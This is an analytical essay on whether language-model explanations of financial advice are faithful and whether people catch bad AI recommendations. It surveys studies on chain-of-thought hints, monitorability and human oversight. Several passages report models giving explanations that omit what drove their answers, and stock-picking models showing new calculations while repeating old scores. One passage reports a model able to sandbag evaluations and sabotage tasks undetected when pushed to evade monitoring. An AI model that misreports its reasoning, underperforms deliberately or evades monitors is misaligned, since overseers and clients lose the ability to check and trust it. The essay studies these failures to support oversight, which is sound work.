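The GPT-5.4 models drew on more of the profile than GPT-4o did, although risk tolerance still had more than half the weight for equities in all three models. The similarity score compares the portfolios of every pair of clients, with identical portfolios scoring 1. By that measure, the newer models personalised less, even though they used more facts.

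Web search had mixed effects. The researchers had to require it, because a model never searched when searching was optional. With search, GPT-4o's feature concentration fell by 65% for cash and by 45% for tax-advantaged accounts. The paper reports a 16% rise for equities, but the sign appears to be wrong. If risk tolerance has a share of 0.81, the concentration can be at most about 0.69, well below the 0.780 without search. A 16% fall would match the appendix almost exactly.

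Search also changed the rationales. Two language models from other companies compared rationales written with and without search, for 100 clients per model. In 87% of comparisons, they rated GPT-5.4 Nano's rationale with search as more relevant to the client's profile. But Nano's portfolios had become more alike, and an adviser who read only the rationales would have thought the advice had improved without noticing that it had become less personal.

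### What a surrogate can establish

A surrogate describes how the outputs vary with the inputs, which is enough for this purpose. If the equity share barely moves when age changes, age made little difference to it, whatever happened inside the model. But each input's weight in the surrogate depends on which clients the researchers invented. Their profiles ranged from conservative to aggressive. If every client had been moderate, risk tolerance would have had no weight because it would not have varied.

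The shares are also averages over 1,000 people, so a time horizon might matter a great deal for the few who will need the money next year even if it matters little for most. The surrogate for GPT-4o's equities leaves about 12% of the variation unexplained, which may come partly from unusual combinations of facts and partly from chance.

High concentration can be reasonable. For tax-advantaged accounts, GPT-4o's allocation depended mainly on whether the client was saving for someone's education, with a share of 84%. The menu included a college savings plan, which is of no use to a client without that goal, so a good human adviser would probably score high on this measure too.

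Ross and Lo note that Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance in a larger set of models and considered it broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory. In the simplest version of that theory, all investors hold the same mix of risky assets, and their attitude to risk determines how much of it they hold. Ross and Lo reply that suitability rules also require attention to the client's capacity for loss. Their reply is more convincing for someone who is about to live on her savings than for a 30-year-old with a steady job, who can follow her own taste for risk fairly safely.

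The 61-year-old client is in that position. Her rationale may cite facts that hardly affected the 80% figure, but this is still only a suspicion, because Ross and Lo did not count how often the rationales cited facts that carried little weight. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a method that would settle the question by finding the concepts that most affect a model's answer and checking whether they are the ones the explanation mentions. The researchers tried it on three models and two sets of questions and found explanations that were plausible but misrepresented what had driven the answers.

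A bank could do the same with its own system. For each fact in the client form, it would record how far the equity share moves when the fact changes and how often the rationale cites that fact. It would need many runs, partly because of rounding. At least 89% of the percentages that Ross and Lo collected without search were multiples of 5, so a single rerun with a different age might return 80% again even if age had a small effect. The bank should also keep the request for a rationale in the prompt when testing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision, so a test without that request could examine different advice.

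### Asking small models about financial data

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared stated and measured influences on models' predictions in three financial tasks: predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences. Four small open models estimated a probability from a table of figures. The researchers asked each model in a separate prompt whether a given feature had a positive, negative or neutral impact, then compared its answer with the direction implied by the feature's SHAP values.

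With three possible answers, guessing would be right a third of the time. When also asked for a short reason, the best model, Gemma-2-9B, matched SHAP on 57% of features, and the worst, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 29%. The researchers suspect that the models based their answers on the features' names, so that a word like "profit" led to a favourable answer regardless of how the model used the number.

These results probably overstate the problem for a bank's system. The models were tiny by current standards and predicted only a little better than chance. The prompt about a feature did not show the model any decision to explain, so it tested the model's general beliefs more than its explanations. "Positive" is also ambiguous in a bankruptcy task, where it could mean good for the company or more likely to go bankrupt. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025)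 reports similar mismatches on loan records from LendingClub. Its scores are less useful than its approach, which is to treat a model's rationale as an unverified claim and look for independent evidence of what drove the prediction.

### Newer models and an unreliable answer

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models newer than GPT-5.4, the most recent model in Ross and Lo's study. The seven came from five providers and included Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study used real households from a US survey. In 2007 and again in 2009, the survey asked the same people the same question about their willingness to take risk, and 41% of households changed their answer.

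The researchers described 800 of these households to each model twice, changing only the risk answer. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so chance explains little of the difference. The result held when the researchers reworded the prompt, including when they told the model to act in the client's best interest.

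Bakshi and colleagues also described 100 other households eleven times each, changing only the answer to the risk question, which ran from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended stock share by 5 to 8 percentage points. At an answer of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age, wealth or time horizon. At that end of the scale, at least, these two models still showed the pattern that Ross and Lo found. Because the researchers varied only the risk answer, they can't say how much the other facts mattered elsewhere on the scale.

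How far *should* the advice move? Bakshi and colleagues borrow an answer from classical test theory, which treats each response as a true attitude plus noise. The share of a surprising answer that an adviser should believe is

$$\lambda=\frac{\rho-R^2}{1-R^2}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the same people's two answers and *R²* is here the share of the variation in answers that their age, income and other facts predict. In the survey these were 0.47 and 0.21, which gives 0.33. If a client's answer is one level bolder than her circumstances would predict, the adviser should treat her as a third of a level bolder. Discounting the answers in this way would have cut the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

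This benchmark assumes that people's attitudes were stable between 2007 and 2009. The financial crisis may have changed them, although answers in a separate laboratory study were almost as unstable over six months without a crisis. The benchmark also treats each model's response to an answer described as "very reliable" as the model's standard for how attitude should affect advice. It raises a question of principle too, because an adviser who discounts what a client says about her own preferences partly overrules her.

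Warning the models that the answer was noisy had the side effect of shifting weight to the client's age and pulling cautious clients' allocations towards the middle, so clients unwilling to take any risk got 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test where the client corrected her earlier answer, one question reduced the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still adjusted their advice when the client confirmed that her attitude had changed.

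Even a faithful rationale for the 61-year-old's recommendation could therefore rest on very little. Suppose she gets 80% because she rated her tolerance at 7, and the rationale gives that reason. If she had ticked 5 that morning, the figure would have been roughly 10 to 16 points lower, and about a third of the people in the laboratory study moved by at least that much.

### Planting a hint

Researchers who test faithfulness more generally often introduce a known influence on the answer. They ask a model a question, record its answer, and then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the chain of thought has left out something that drove the answer.

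A bank could run the same test on advice, for example by adding a note to a client's file that head office is promoting a particular fund this month. If the model then picks that fund and its rationale covers only low fees, the rationale is unfaithful. The bank can tell this without deciding which fund was best.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. It tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints in only 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, training led models to exploit such hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

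Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% of those that cited a Stanford professor, and 36% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. This is discouraging for financial advice, which is more likely to be influenced by an expert's opinion, the client's own suggestion or last year's recommendation than by unauthorised information.

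Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, against 39% in the earlier study, but the two studies do not show that models became more honest in a year. Young gives three likely reasons for the higher figure: his hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and his test counted more things as an acknowledgement. The scoring method alone makes a large difference. One language model judged 70% of his cases faithful, while a combination of keyword rules and other judges put the figure at 83%.

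Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, using a cruder keyword search. On average, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases and the final answer in about 29%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap may instead arise because the prompt asked for one option out of four, which called for little discussion in the final answer. Under either explanation, a client who sees only the final answer will usually miss an acknowledgement that appears in the chain of thought.

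The hint test can show that a model's explanation is incomplete, but an explanation that mentions the planted fund promotion may still omit other influences that nobody planted. An explanation that omits the hint may still have some value, since it could pass the prediction test that Mayne and colleagues used.

### Reasoning that is useful to a monitor

A compliance department may only want to catch certain faults in a recommendation, such as favouring a fund that pays commission, and may not need a faithful account of everything that led to it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that being able to catch such faults is separate from faithfulness. A behaviour is *monitorable* if a given monitor, human or automated, can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline.

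One experiment used the professor type of hint. A monitor had to tell which answers the hint had changed, and it got all 22 cases right. But checking whether the final answer was the hinted one would have given the same result without reading the reasoning. The researchers then made seven attempts to find a specific place in the network that carried the hint's influence, and none held up. Most of the chains of thought mentioned the professor, but the researchers could not establish that the mention reflected how the hint had acted, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unknown.

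In their other experiment, DeepSeek-14B analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed 15 of 59 verdicts, more than removing any of five random directions did. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer. But when a panel of three language models judged the analyses, it gave exactly the right grade to only 42% of them, even though it was given the correct answers. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the panel accepted a coherent explanation of a memory error that could not occur.

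A bank that tests one of these properties therefore can't claim the other on that evidence. If its monitor reliably catches recommendations that favour the commission-paying fund, the bank can use it for that purpose, but it still has no grounds for telling a client that the chain of thought shows how the model actually arrived at her 80%. Li and colleagues would want the bank to state which links in the argument it has tested, which it has assumed, and what kind of text it examined. The kind of text matters because a provider may release only a summary of the chain of thought, which can leave out hesitations the monitor relies on.

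Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there, and incriminating information appears less often. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

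These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, an instruction no sensible adviser would give. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI has found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. But a bank that approves a system because reviewers can read its chain of thought should repeat the check with each new model. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

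### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 is still the clearest example of comparing a model's stated reasoning with its internal computation. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made up of *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features fed into others on the way to the answer, a method called *circuit tracing*. Claude had described using the schoolbook method, but the researchers found two parallel paths instead.

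Rerunning the model on other sums would not easily have uncovered this, because both methods give 95. Input tests show which facts affect the output, but two procedures that use those facts differently can produce the same outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internals can test a proposed explanation by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

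Only a little work of this kind has been done in finance. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses a network's internal activity so that only a few features are active at a time. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) explains that people can inspect a handful of active features much more easily than thousands of overlapping signals. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) lists earlier uses of sparse autoencoders in work on trading strategies, sentiment, hallucinations and the prediction of earnings surprises. None of that work traces why a client got a particular portfolio.

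The closest study is *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which examines investment judgments and is still a preliminary draft. Liu and Liu wrote a specific risk disclosure, such as a large settlement payment, for each of twelve US companies and inserted it into text from the company's filings. They measured how much the disclosure changed a model's probability of recommending a sale, compared with neutral text of the same length. They then added increasing amounts of unrelated text around the disclosure.

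In a short document of 2,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words), the disclosure raised the probability of a sell recommendation by 3.2 percentage points. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, its effect became indistinguishable from that of neutral text. But when the researchers asked about the disclosure directly, the model still found it for all twelve companies at 128,000 tokens. They found the same pattern with real disclosures in 20 complete annual reports. The largest open model they tested still showed an effect of 3.4 points at full length, so the effect persists in longer documents with better models, but there is no evidence that it persists at every length.

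The internal measurements help to explain how this happens. The risk remained clearly encoded where the model had read it, but the information failed to reach the decision, and standard methods could no longer find it at the point where the model produced its judgment. The researchers also copied part of the model's running summary of the text from one document to another. Erasing the disclosure from that summary removed about two-thirds of the disclosure's influence, even though the original words were still available. Implanting it in a document that had never contained it recreated nearly half of the influence.

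This could easily mislead an adviser with a long client file. If she asks whether the file mentions the client's retirement date, the model will probably quote it correctly, and she may take this as proof that the recommendation allowed for it. Liu and Liu show that a model can quote a fact correctly without taking it into account in its decision. Letting the model reason for longer did not restore the disclosure's influence, and having it summarise the document in chunks made things worse. A short, structured restatement of the relevant facts just before the decision did help, raising the effect to 8.5 points at full length. A firm could put the client's age, horizon and need for cash in that position, then vary them to check whether the advice changes.

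Most banks could apply that remedy, but they could not repeat the internal measurements on a model they had bought.

### Ten months of stock picking

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), researchers at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, checked the working that models showed for real investment decisions. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 companies in Spain's main share index at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. For each set of scores, they simulated buying the five highest-ranked shares and selling short the five lowest. The models could not have known the results because they scored the companies before each month's trading.

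They used three kinds of prompt. A naïve prompt asked which shares would beat the market and left the method to the model. A structured prompt prescribed twelve financial measures and their weights. In the supervised version, a person reviewed the structured answers and had the model correct its mistakes over several rounds. (The paper calls this chain-of-thought reasoning, although the human correction is what sets it apart.)

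The researchers sorted the faults they found into four classes:

| Class of failure | One example | What a reader would need to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving data | The accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German firm, in place of those of Amadeus IT Group | The original source |
| Interpreting finance | A low price relative to earnings counted against a share, though it can mean that the share is cheap | Some financial training |
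| Calculating | A weighted score of 0.71 where the figures gave 0.56 | A calculator |
| Reviewing and disclosing its own work | An error acknowledged in words but left in the calculation | The patience to recompute a corrected answer |

Most of these are ordinary mistakes that a model could make while reporting its method faithfully. Some, however, are direct evidence that it did not, because figures that don't lead to the displayed score can't have produced it. In several cases a model displayed new calculations but repeated its score from an earlier answer. In another it gave every bank the same default score of 0.85, and in another it could not reproduce the factors behind a score of 0.72. A reader can spot such a mismatch in a single answer, but only when the justification is arithmetic, and not when it is a claim such as that four years is long enough to recover from a fall in the market.

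The simulated portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month with the naïve prompt, 2.24% with the structured prompt and 3.04% with supervision. The 0.35% is indistinguishable from luck. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that models can beat the market but need human oversight to do so reliably, though they acknowledge that ten months is a very short record. The evidence is stronger for the structured prompt than for supervision. The extra 0.8 points from supervision could easily be chance, and across all 35 shares the supervised scores predicted the right direction 57.1% of the time, slightly less often than the unsupervised structured ones at 57.9%.

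The models' arithmetic improved over the ten months and they invented fewer figures, but all four classes of failure still occurred in January 2026. The paper gives no error rates because they would depend heavily on the prompt and the model version. According to the paper, the errors were easy to miss because the explanations remained coherent even when the numbers were wrong. Specialists at a securities regulator found the errors while looking for mistakes, but the naïve prompt was meant to represent investors who would not be checking.

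## Experiments on whether people catch bad recommendations

Researchers test whether clients, loan officers and advisers notice bad recommendations by showing people a mix of good and bad ones and counting how many of each they accept. Unlike a firm with an override log, they know which recommendations are bad because they chose or planted the errors.

### Measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad

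The most useful measure is the difference between two rates of acceptance:

$$G=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{correct})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

An adviser who approves every recommendation, or refuses every one, has a gap of zero because they approve good and bad recommendations at the same rate.

Suppose the advisers at a firm accept 80% of correct recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. After the firm adds a written explanation to each recommendation, they accept 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A staff survey would probably find that trust in the system has risen. But the gap between the two acceptance rates has fallen from 40 points to 30, so the advisers have become worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

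Whether the explanation helps depends on how often the system is wrong. If half of 100 recommendations are bad, the advisers make 70 right decisions without the explanation and 65 with it. If only 10 are bad, they make 78 right decisions without it and 85 with it, because they accept nine more good recommendations and only two more bad ones. The firm still loses out if accepting a bad recommendation costs more than four and a half times as much as turning down a good one, which is quite possible when the recommendation is to move a pension.

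*Overreliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is a behavior rather than a feeling. Trust can lead to it, but so can a wish to save time. One common cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without questioning it. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and ignore good advice because it comes from a machine.

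Testing whether people catch bad recommendations requires a right answer, which portfolio decisions rarely have. Experimenters therefore mostly use other tasks, such as judging a refused loan or an exam answer. Their results apply only indirectly to questions such as whether a 61-year-old client should hold 80% of her portfolio in equities.

### Explaining a refused loan

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the FCA, recruited 8,860 UK adults online and paid them for correct answers. Each participant saw five invented credit applications. Every application came with the applicant's profile, an algorithm's decision and an explanation, and the participant had to accept or challenge the decision.

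Two of the decisions, an approval and a refusal, were correct. The researchers had classed the other three, all refusals, as mistakes. In one, the algorithm used a debt-collection record that the applicant's profile contradicted. In another, it used only debt collections and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out several relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but did not explain how the algorithm used them. The others showed which facts the algorithm had considered and how much each counted. The fullest also gave the exact rule, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept". The table gives the share of participants who judged each decision correctly.

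| Explanation | Correct approval | Correct refusal | Wrong data | Reliance on one fact | Relevant facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 96% | 94% | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Facts used and their importance | 97% | 95% | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| Facts used, importance, averages and sources | 97% | 94% | 94% | 71% | 36% |
| The same, plus the exact rule | 96% | 94% | 92% | 59% | 31% |

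Average acceptance was about 68 points higher for the two correct decisions than for the three wrong ones among people who saw only the data, and about 56 points higher among those who also saw the rule. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups came from the two cases where the algorithm's logic was at fault.

These explanations were faithful, because the algorithm was a small decision tree and the researchers could state exactly what it did. The participants who saw that statement did worst, even though 85% of them could name the most important fact, compared with 67% of those who saw only the data. They were also slightly more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% against 72%), so a bank that surveyed its customers on these points would conclude that the fullest explanation was the best one.

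Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Errors may be harder to spot when people have more to read, or a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule is sensible. The second reason seems to fit the results better. In the case where the algorithm relied on one fact, adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation cut detection by about 12 points, even though a short rule adds little reading. But the experiment can't separate the two reasons.

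Every group received some explanation, because the researchers thought that asking people to judge a decision with no information about it would reveal little. The results therefore show only that explaining the logic was worse than listing the data, not that explanations are worse than none. All three errors were also wrongful refusals, so the experiment can't show whether a customer would notice that a lender had approved a loan she couldn't afford, an error she might be less inclined to look for.

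### Investors who receive reasons

Firms often hope that explaining advice will persuade clients to accept it. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) tested this with real savings at a French *robo-adviser*, an online service that recommends a portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. The service scored each client from 2 to 10, and a higher score meant more shares in the portfolio. Clients signed 4,645 contracts over 105 days. Before signing about half of these, they had seen a bar chart showing how much weight factors such as investment horizon and attitude to risk carried for people with the same score.

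Clients accepted the recommended score in 54.6% of cases without the chart and 55.3% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial of this size would have detected a large effect but could have missed one of two or three percentage points. When clients rejected the recommendation, the chart had no reliable effect on how far they moved from it.

Many of them seem to have decided in advance what they wanted. Of the 2,093 who chose a different score, 1,645 chose a riskier one. A score of 9 meant putting 80% in shares, as in the recommendation to the 61-year-old client. Fewer than 40% of the people who received that score accepted it, and a substantial fraction moved to 100%.

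The trial was more realistic than laboratory studies, but it measured only whether clients accepted the recommendations. Nobody determined which recommendations were unsuitable, so the results don't distinguish clients who rejected bad ones from clients who rejected good ones. The trial also covered only people who went on to sign, so it can't show whether the chart put anyone off signing. And because the chart described the typical client with a given score, it would not have revealed that someone had entered the wrong retirement date.

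*Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, an earlier French study from 2023, did test whether explanations led people to rely on a robo-adviser when they should. It used a simplified robo-adviser for life insurance, which European law requires sellers to justify with reasons based on the client's characteristics. Compared with no explanation, such reasons improved neither people's understanding nor their ability to rely on the advice appropriately. When the reasons were presented more like a dialogue, people trusted the recommendations more, sometimes to their own detriment. This result is worrying because chatbots present everything as dialogue, although the robo-adviser in the study was much simpler than a language model.

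The FCA has also tested text from a language model on consumers, in a pilot described in *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025). People had to choose a savings account using a conventional page of questions and answers, a chatbot with answers written by a language model, or both. Those with only the chatbot were worse at choosing the right account than either other group, and those with both did no better than those with only the page.

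Part of the reason was that few people used the chatbot much, perhaps because they could only pick from a list of questions. But even those who used it a lot chose worse than the people with the page. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor choices at least partly to how the chatbot presented its information. The wording was probably not the main problem. In a separate pilot, FCA staff rated a language model's definitions of financial terms, and more than 90% scored 4 or 5 out of 5 on every criterion, including accuracy. A modern chatbot that lets people ask their own questions might do better, but a firm can't find that out by having experts grade the answers.

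The savings pilot measured whether people reached a good decision, not whether they caught a bad recommendation. Ahmed and colleagues also cite FCA research from 2022 in which a simple automated adviser significantly improved borrowers' repayment decisions. So people can benefit from sound automated advice even if they are bad at checking it.

### Professionals with an AI adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose between two applicants, for a loan or a job, twelve times.

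The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game. In the lending version, they received a sum that tripled in value and could return any amount of it. The bankers' pay depended on how much a chosen applicant had returned, and averaged €4.40. One group chose applicants without help. Another saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not. Both AIs came with LIME explanations, shown as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic, and the researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

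The professionals largely ignored the AI's grades. Even when the AI placed one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Following the AI would have earned most of them significantly more, but they earned no more with an AI than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

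The small remaining influence still changed who got chosen. Without an AI, the participants tended to favour women. With the fair AI that tendency disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but those participants followed it no less than others followed the fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission unit, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

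That seems right, since even a slight push in one direction adds up when a bank decides on thousands of loans. The professionals often disagreed with the AI, but they disagreed with good and bad advice alike, so their disagreement wasn't a sign of careful checking either.

The acceptance gap is hard to apply to this experiment because the "wrong" advice was discriminatory, yet the generic AI that gave it predicted repayment better than the fair one. A participant who followed it could therefore earn more by discriminating. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, professionals tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out. Every AI group saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the plus and minus signs helped or harmed.

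### Explanations that a language model writes

In all of these experiments except the savings pilot, the reasons followed a fixed format. A language model can argue for its answer in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, from before chatbots were in wide use, as showing that explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was right.

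Palod and colleagues gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model's answer was right for four problems and wrong for four. Participants judged each answer and earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problem, which is roughly the position of a client reading a rationale for her portfolio.

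Each participant saw one of five formats:

| What came with the problem | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| The answer and a summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| The answer and the full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
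| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, as critics of explanations would expect, but it raised acceptance of correct answers by much more, so the gap between the two widened. Palod and colleagues conclude that the two-sided argument (for and against) was the only format that improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support "only", because every explanation produced a wider gap than the bare answer, and the full chain of thought did as well as the two-sided argument. The two-sided argument did best at reducing acceptance of wrong answers.

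Even that is uncertain, because each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgments from 25 people. The largest difference between two gaps in the table, about 15 points, could plausibly be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that people are bad at this task in general, since they accepted around half of the wrong answers with every format.

Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They found the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the chain of thought in 56.5%, although a separate model had written the argument after the answer was produced. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. An explanation that seemed poor apparently made them more skeptical of the answer, often rightly.

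Firms may lose this signal as language models write better. A muddled rationale for putting 80% of a portfolio in equities would make an adviser look again, but a polished one for the same portfolio might not. People also can't be relied on to sense that a rationale is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which readers who saw a single response rated it equally trustworthy whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful.

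### Four attempts at a remedy

The simplest remedy is to have the model argue both sides. For the client of 61, the case against 80% might be that if the market fell in the year before she retires, she would have no salary from which to rebuild her savings. Her adviser may already know this, but if he reads only the case for the portfolio, he has no reason to think of it. In the exam experiment, the format seemed most useful to people who thought they could solve the problem given more time. They judged 64% of answers correctly with both sides, against 47% with the answer alone. People who said they already knew the answer did worse with both sides (62%) than with the answer alone (80%). These subgroups are small, but the pattern suggests that a format designed for clients may distract an expert.

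Another idea is to show people the model's confidence in each recommendation. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 with an older kind of AI, in an experiment that Palod and colleagues describe. They found that confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated, meaning that people relied more on the AI when it was more likely to be right, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Suppose a system marks 100 recommendations as 60% certain, and 40 of them are bad. An adviser who sees the score knows to be wary of all 100 but still can't tell which 40 to refuse.

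A language model's stated confidence may also be wrong. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that this confidence is often too high, particularly on specialised questions, and that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they see its default explanations. It may be more useful to explain where the doubt comes from. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this for automated fact-checking, in which a model compares a claim with documents. The thesis also distinguishes an explanation's *utility*, meaning whether it helps people achieve their goal, from its faithfulness and plausibility. In finance, a statement that two documents in the client's file give different retirement dates would have more obvious utility than "70% confident", because the adviser could ring the client and ask.

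Fact-checking is easier than checking advice, because people can look up whether a company reported a loss last year but not how much risk a 61-year-old should take. Even in fact-checking, Si and colleagues concluded in the title of a 2024 paper that language models help people verify claims "except when they are convincingly wrong".

Citing sources that the reader can check has the most encouraging result. In an experiment with general knowledge questions, Kim and colleagues (2025, as reported by Palod and colleagues) found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies in an explanation each reduced reliance on wrong answers. A firm could apply this by linking each fact in a rationale to the line of the questionnaire or fund document it came from.

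Readers can use such links to check the facts, but not whether those facts influenced the recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues note that citations help make a model's text look authoritative, so the links can also do harm if nobody opens them.

A firm can make the reviewer decide before she sees the recommendation. This is one of several designs, known as *cognitive forcing*, that make people think about a case for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in a 2021 paper that such designs can reduce overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that people less inclined to effortful thinking are more likely to overrely.

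An adviser who writes down 50% before the system proposes 80% has at least formed a view, and the firm has a record of it. If she then approves 80%, her manager can ask what changed her mind. But she has to do much of the work that the system was supposed to save. She may also stick to a first answer that was worse than the model's. People with firm preferences may have done this at the French robo-adviser, but the trial could not establish whether the clients who moved to 100% in shares were mistaken.

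Any of these remedies can reduce overreliance without improving judgment. If a warning makes the advisers at the hypothetical firm accept 70% of correct recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, instead of 80% and 40%, they let through fewer bad portfolios. But they are no better at telling good recommendations from bad, because the gap between the two rates is still 40 points. Palod and colleagues report roughly this result from Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), who compared several ways of changing people's reliance on language models and found that overreliance fell but appropriate reliance did not improve. A firm that tests a remedy should therefore count the good recommendations its staff refuse as well as the bad ones they accept.

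### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, argues that explanations often disappoint because an explanation helps a person catch errors only if it lets her verify the answer, and verifying is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than working out the answer herself. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, but a recommended portfolio is not.

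The FCA's loan experiment fits this account well. Participants could catch the wrong debt-collection record by comparing two entries on the screen, and at least 92% caught it whichever explanation they saw. Recognizing that the algorithm had relied on one fact took some judgment about lending, and between 59% and 77% managed it. Catching the last error required noticing what the algorithm had left out, and most people missed it with three of the four explanations. Explanations that named the facts the algorithm used made the first error slightly easier to catch but the other two harder.

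The exam experiment fits less well with the claim that explanations help only by letting people check the answers. Most participants could not check them, yet the explanations seemed to help a little. One possible reason is that bad answers tend to come with worse explanations, so readers can pick up clues without checking anything. But so few people took part that the apparent benefit may not be real, and such clues are of little use when a model writes equally well when it is wrong.

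The 61-year-old client's adviser can confirm her age, her retirement date and a fund's fees in a few minutes, and he can redo a sum with a calculator. It takes longer to check the claim that four years is long enough to recover from a market fall. He would have to consider her other income, her spending and how she would react to a loss, which is most of the work of advising her. If that takes an hour and reading the rationale takes two minutes, the rationale is of little use to him as a check. He can do the hour's work anyway, in which case he hardly needs the rationale, or he can accept the claim without checking it.

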